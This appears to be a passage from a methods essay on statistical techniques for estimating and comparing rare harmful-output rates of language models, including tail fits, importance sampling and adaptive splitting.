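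Neither toy model has first-order dominance, because B is less likely to exceed u + 1 and A is less likely to exceed u + 3. Someone who only counts failures above u + 1 should therefore choose B. Model A does have second-order dominance, so someone for whom harm accelerates with severity should choose A.

Dominance is hard to establish from a small sample because it covers levels above the highest observed score. Standard tests of whole distributions also have little power in the tail. With 1,000 outputs per model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reaches significance only if the two distributions differ by at least 6.1 percentage points at some score. The difference cannot be that large at a level that each model exceeds at most 5% of the time. A practical substitute is to fix three or four severity levels in advance, compare how many outputs from each model exceed each level with an exact test,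 and correct for the number of tests. This can show that a model is worse at some levels, but not that the other model dominates it.

### Priors and pooling

A prior on the difference in ξ describes which values are plausible before the evaluator sees the scores. If the prior and the estimate are both roughly normal, the combined estimate is their average, weighted by one over the squared standard deviation of each. Suppose two models with 50 exceedances each have an estimated difference of 0.57 with a standard error of 0.23. With priors centred on zero, the results are:

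| Prior standard deviation | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.09 to 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.72 |
| No prior | 0.57 | 0.12 to 1.02 |

The choice of prior largely determines the conclusion here. Published estimates for language models are too few and too dependent on the scoring scale to justify any particular prior.

Pooling uses information from the other models in the evaluation. In partial pooling, the evaluator assumes that the models' shapes vary around a common value and moves each estimate towards the average. If the true shapes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.14, each estimate ends up about a third as far from the average as it started. This should improve forecasts for individual models, but it does little to show that two of them differ.

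Full pooling assumes that all the models have the same shape ξ, so they can differ only in exceedance rate and scale. This makes smaller differences in scale detectable. With 50 exceedances per model, shapes near 0 and enough models to estimate the common ξ well, the smallest ratio of scales that a test can detect with 80% power falls from about 2.2 to 1.75. Because the method assumes equal shapes, the evaluator should not report their equality as a finding.

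### Fixing the tail family

A stronger assumption is that the tail belongs to a known family, such as the exponential. Ahn and colleagues found that their GPD fits needed more samples than direct counting unless failures were rarer than about one in a million. The fits did even worse on data from another heavy-tailed distribution, where more than a billion samples did not bring estimates of a probability of about one in a million within 10% of the truth at any threshold they tried.

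Maximum likelihood does better than the Hill-based method, but its gain over counting is modest for moderately rare failures. The table shows how many times as many prompts direct counting requires as maximum likelihood for the same relative standard error. The figures come from large-sample formulas and assume an exponential tail that starts at the 95th percentile.

| Failure rate | Compared with a GPD fit | Compared with an exponential fit |
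|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21 | 420 |

Most of the benefit in the last column comes from assuming the shape instead of estimating it. If the true shape is 0.1, an exponential fit underestimates a failure rate of one in 10,000 by a factor of 4.7, and a rate of one in a million by a factor of about 840. Ahn and colleagues give a similar warning. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the probability of exceeding 16.3 was about 1,000 times as high under a fitted GPD as under a fitted normal distribution.

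### Forecasts from the ten largest probabilities

Jones and colleagues also fix the tail family in their straight-line forecasts, but on a transformed scale. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled output shows a specified behaviour, and convert it to the score −log(−log p). They then fit a line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.

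The straight-line forecasts extrapolated from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous substances, they were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a distribution to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Together with the average error, this implies that the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

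Some of the error comes from the particular queries in the test set. Averaging forecasts from 1,000 random test sets roughly halved the error in a related task, forecasting how often queries pass a high elicitation probability, but a developer usually has only one test set. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and leave such estimates to future work. Even if the line is the right model, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of at least about 32% of its value.

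One of their experiments used such forecasts to predict which of two models would generate the test query with the highest elicitation probability for a given computing budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the true probabilities differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding where to focus testing, but they are weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

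### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives a harmful output to a particular prompt. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, and gives each harmful output x the weight

w(x) = (probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the altered model).

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful outputs divided by the number of outputs sampled. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and a tenth of the altered model's outputs are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful outputs, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need more than half a million outputs for the same precision.

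Real weights vary, which makes the savings much smaller. If one of the 50 harmful outputs carries half of the total weight, the estimate is only about as precise as one from four equally weighted outputs. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But they checked their estimates for harmful requests against 10,000 direct samples, which at that rate contain one harmful output on average. They also excluded prompts for which direct sampling found no harmful outputs, so the comparison does not test the rarest cases.

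The altered model may almost never produce some kinds of harmful output that the original model produces. Most samples would then miss these outputs, and the estimate would usually be too low, with a misleadingly small standard error. To limit this risk, Angell and colleagues keep the altered model close to the original, for instance by mixing the two models' probabilities for each word.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. It also accounts only for variation between outputs to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a prompt could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a comparison of two models still needs many prompts.

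### Adaptive splitting

Adaptive splitting can search for rare failures across prompts. Eshra and colleagues use a version that needs only the model's responses:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a specified distribution and score the responses.
2. Set a level that the worst tenth of the responses reach, and keep their 100 prompts.
3. Make random changes to the kept prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response below the level, until there are 1,000 prompts again. A further acceptance rule keeps the prompts representative of the part of the original distribution above the level.
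4. Repeat with higher levels until the target score is within reach.

The estimated probability is 0.1 raised to the number of completed levels, times the share of the final set that reaches the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, Eshra and colleagues estimated that about one prompt in 3,000 leads to a response of at least 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models generate). They used 3,700 responses; direct sampling with the same number would find about one that long. If the prompts at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 responses to match it. The real error is larger because the new prompts are variations on the 100 that survived.

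Eshra and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but they did not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities. Changing the distribution of prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. A comparison is therefore meaningful only if both models are tested on the same distribution, and even then it may not reflect real use.

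The levels also contain information about the shape, ξ. Under a GPD, the gap between the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels is 10^ξ times the gap between the one-in-10 and one-in-100 levels. For Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, the three levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, which gives ξ ≈ 0.88. At medium effort they were 492, 1,022 and 2,243, which gives ξ ≈ 0.36. But a GPD with ξ = 0.36 would put the one-in-4,300 level at medium effort near 3,700 tokens, and the splitting estimate was 6,000. Either the levels are noisy or a single GPD does not fit the tail.

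*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested a version of splitting that works on internal activations in three small language models. It estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction, for true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling over prompts often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias than the main competing method, which tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting performed better or tied when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, and the competing method performed better when underestimates were penalized much more.

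If a method overestimates two models' failure rates by the same factor, their ratio is still right. But the rival method's overestimation grew as the events became rarer, so it would tend to understate how much safer the better model is.

### Matching the comparison to the decision

The exact comparison of counts is the best starting point for choosing between two models, if the test produces enough failures at a severity level that matters. With equal numbers of independent outputs, fewer than six failures in total cannot give a significant difference at the 5% level, because even a split of 0 to 5 has a p-value of about 0.06. Tail magnitude is the better measure if the failures vary widely in severity and their scores are roughly proportional to harm.

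To make decisions about failures too rare to appear in the test, evaluators need either more extreme outputs or an assumption about the tail. A developer with access to the weights can use importance sampling for known risky prompts. An outside tester with only query access can use splitting if they have a credible distribution of prompts to search. Forecasts from a few extreme scores are good enough for choosing which model to test further.

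An evaluator who has only a fixed set of scores can forecast failures under several shapes and check whether the decision changes. A fixed-k interval can help the evaluator choose the range of shapes to try. The company in the earlier example has a million outputs a day, a limit of ten serious failures a day, and a baseline model with 5% of outputs above u and σ = 1. For scores above u + 10, the forecast is 2.3 failures a day if ξ is 0 and 206 if ξ is 0.2, so the company needs more data before it can decide. With 10,000 outputs a day, the forecasts are 0.02 and 2.1. Both are within the limit, so the company does not need to know which shape is right.
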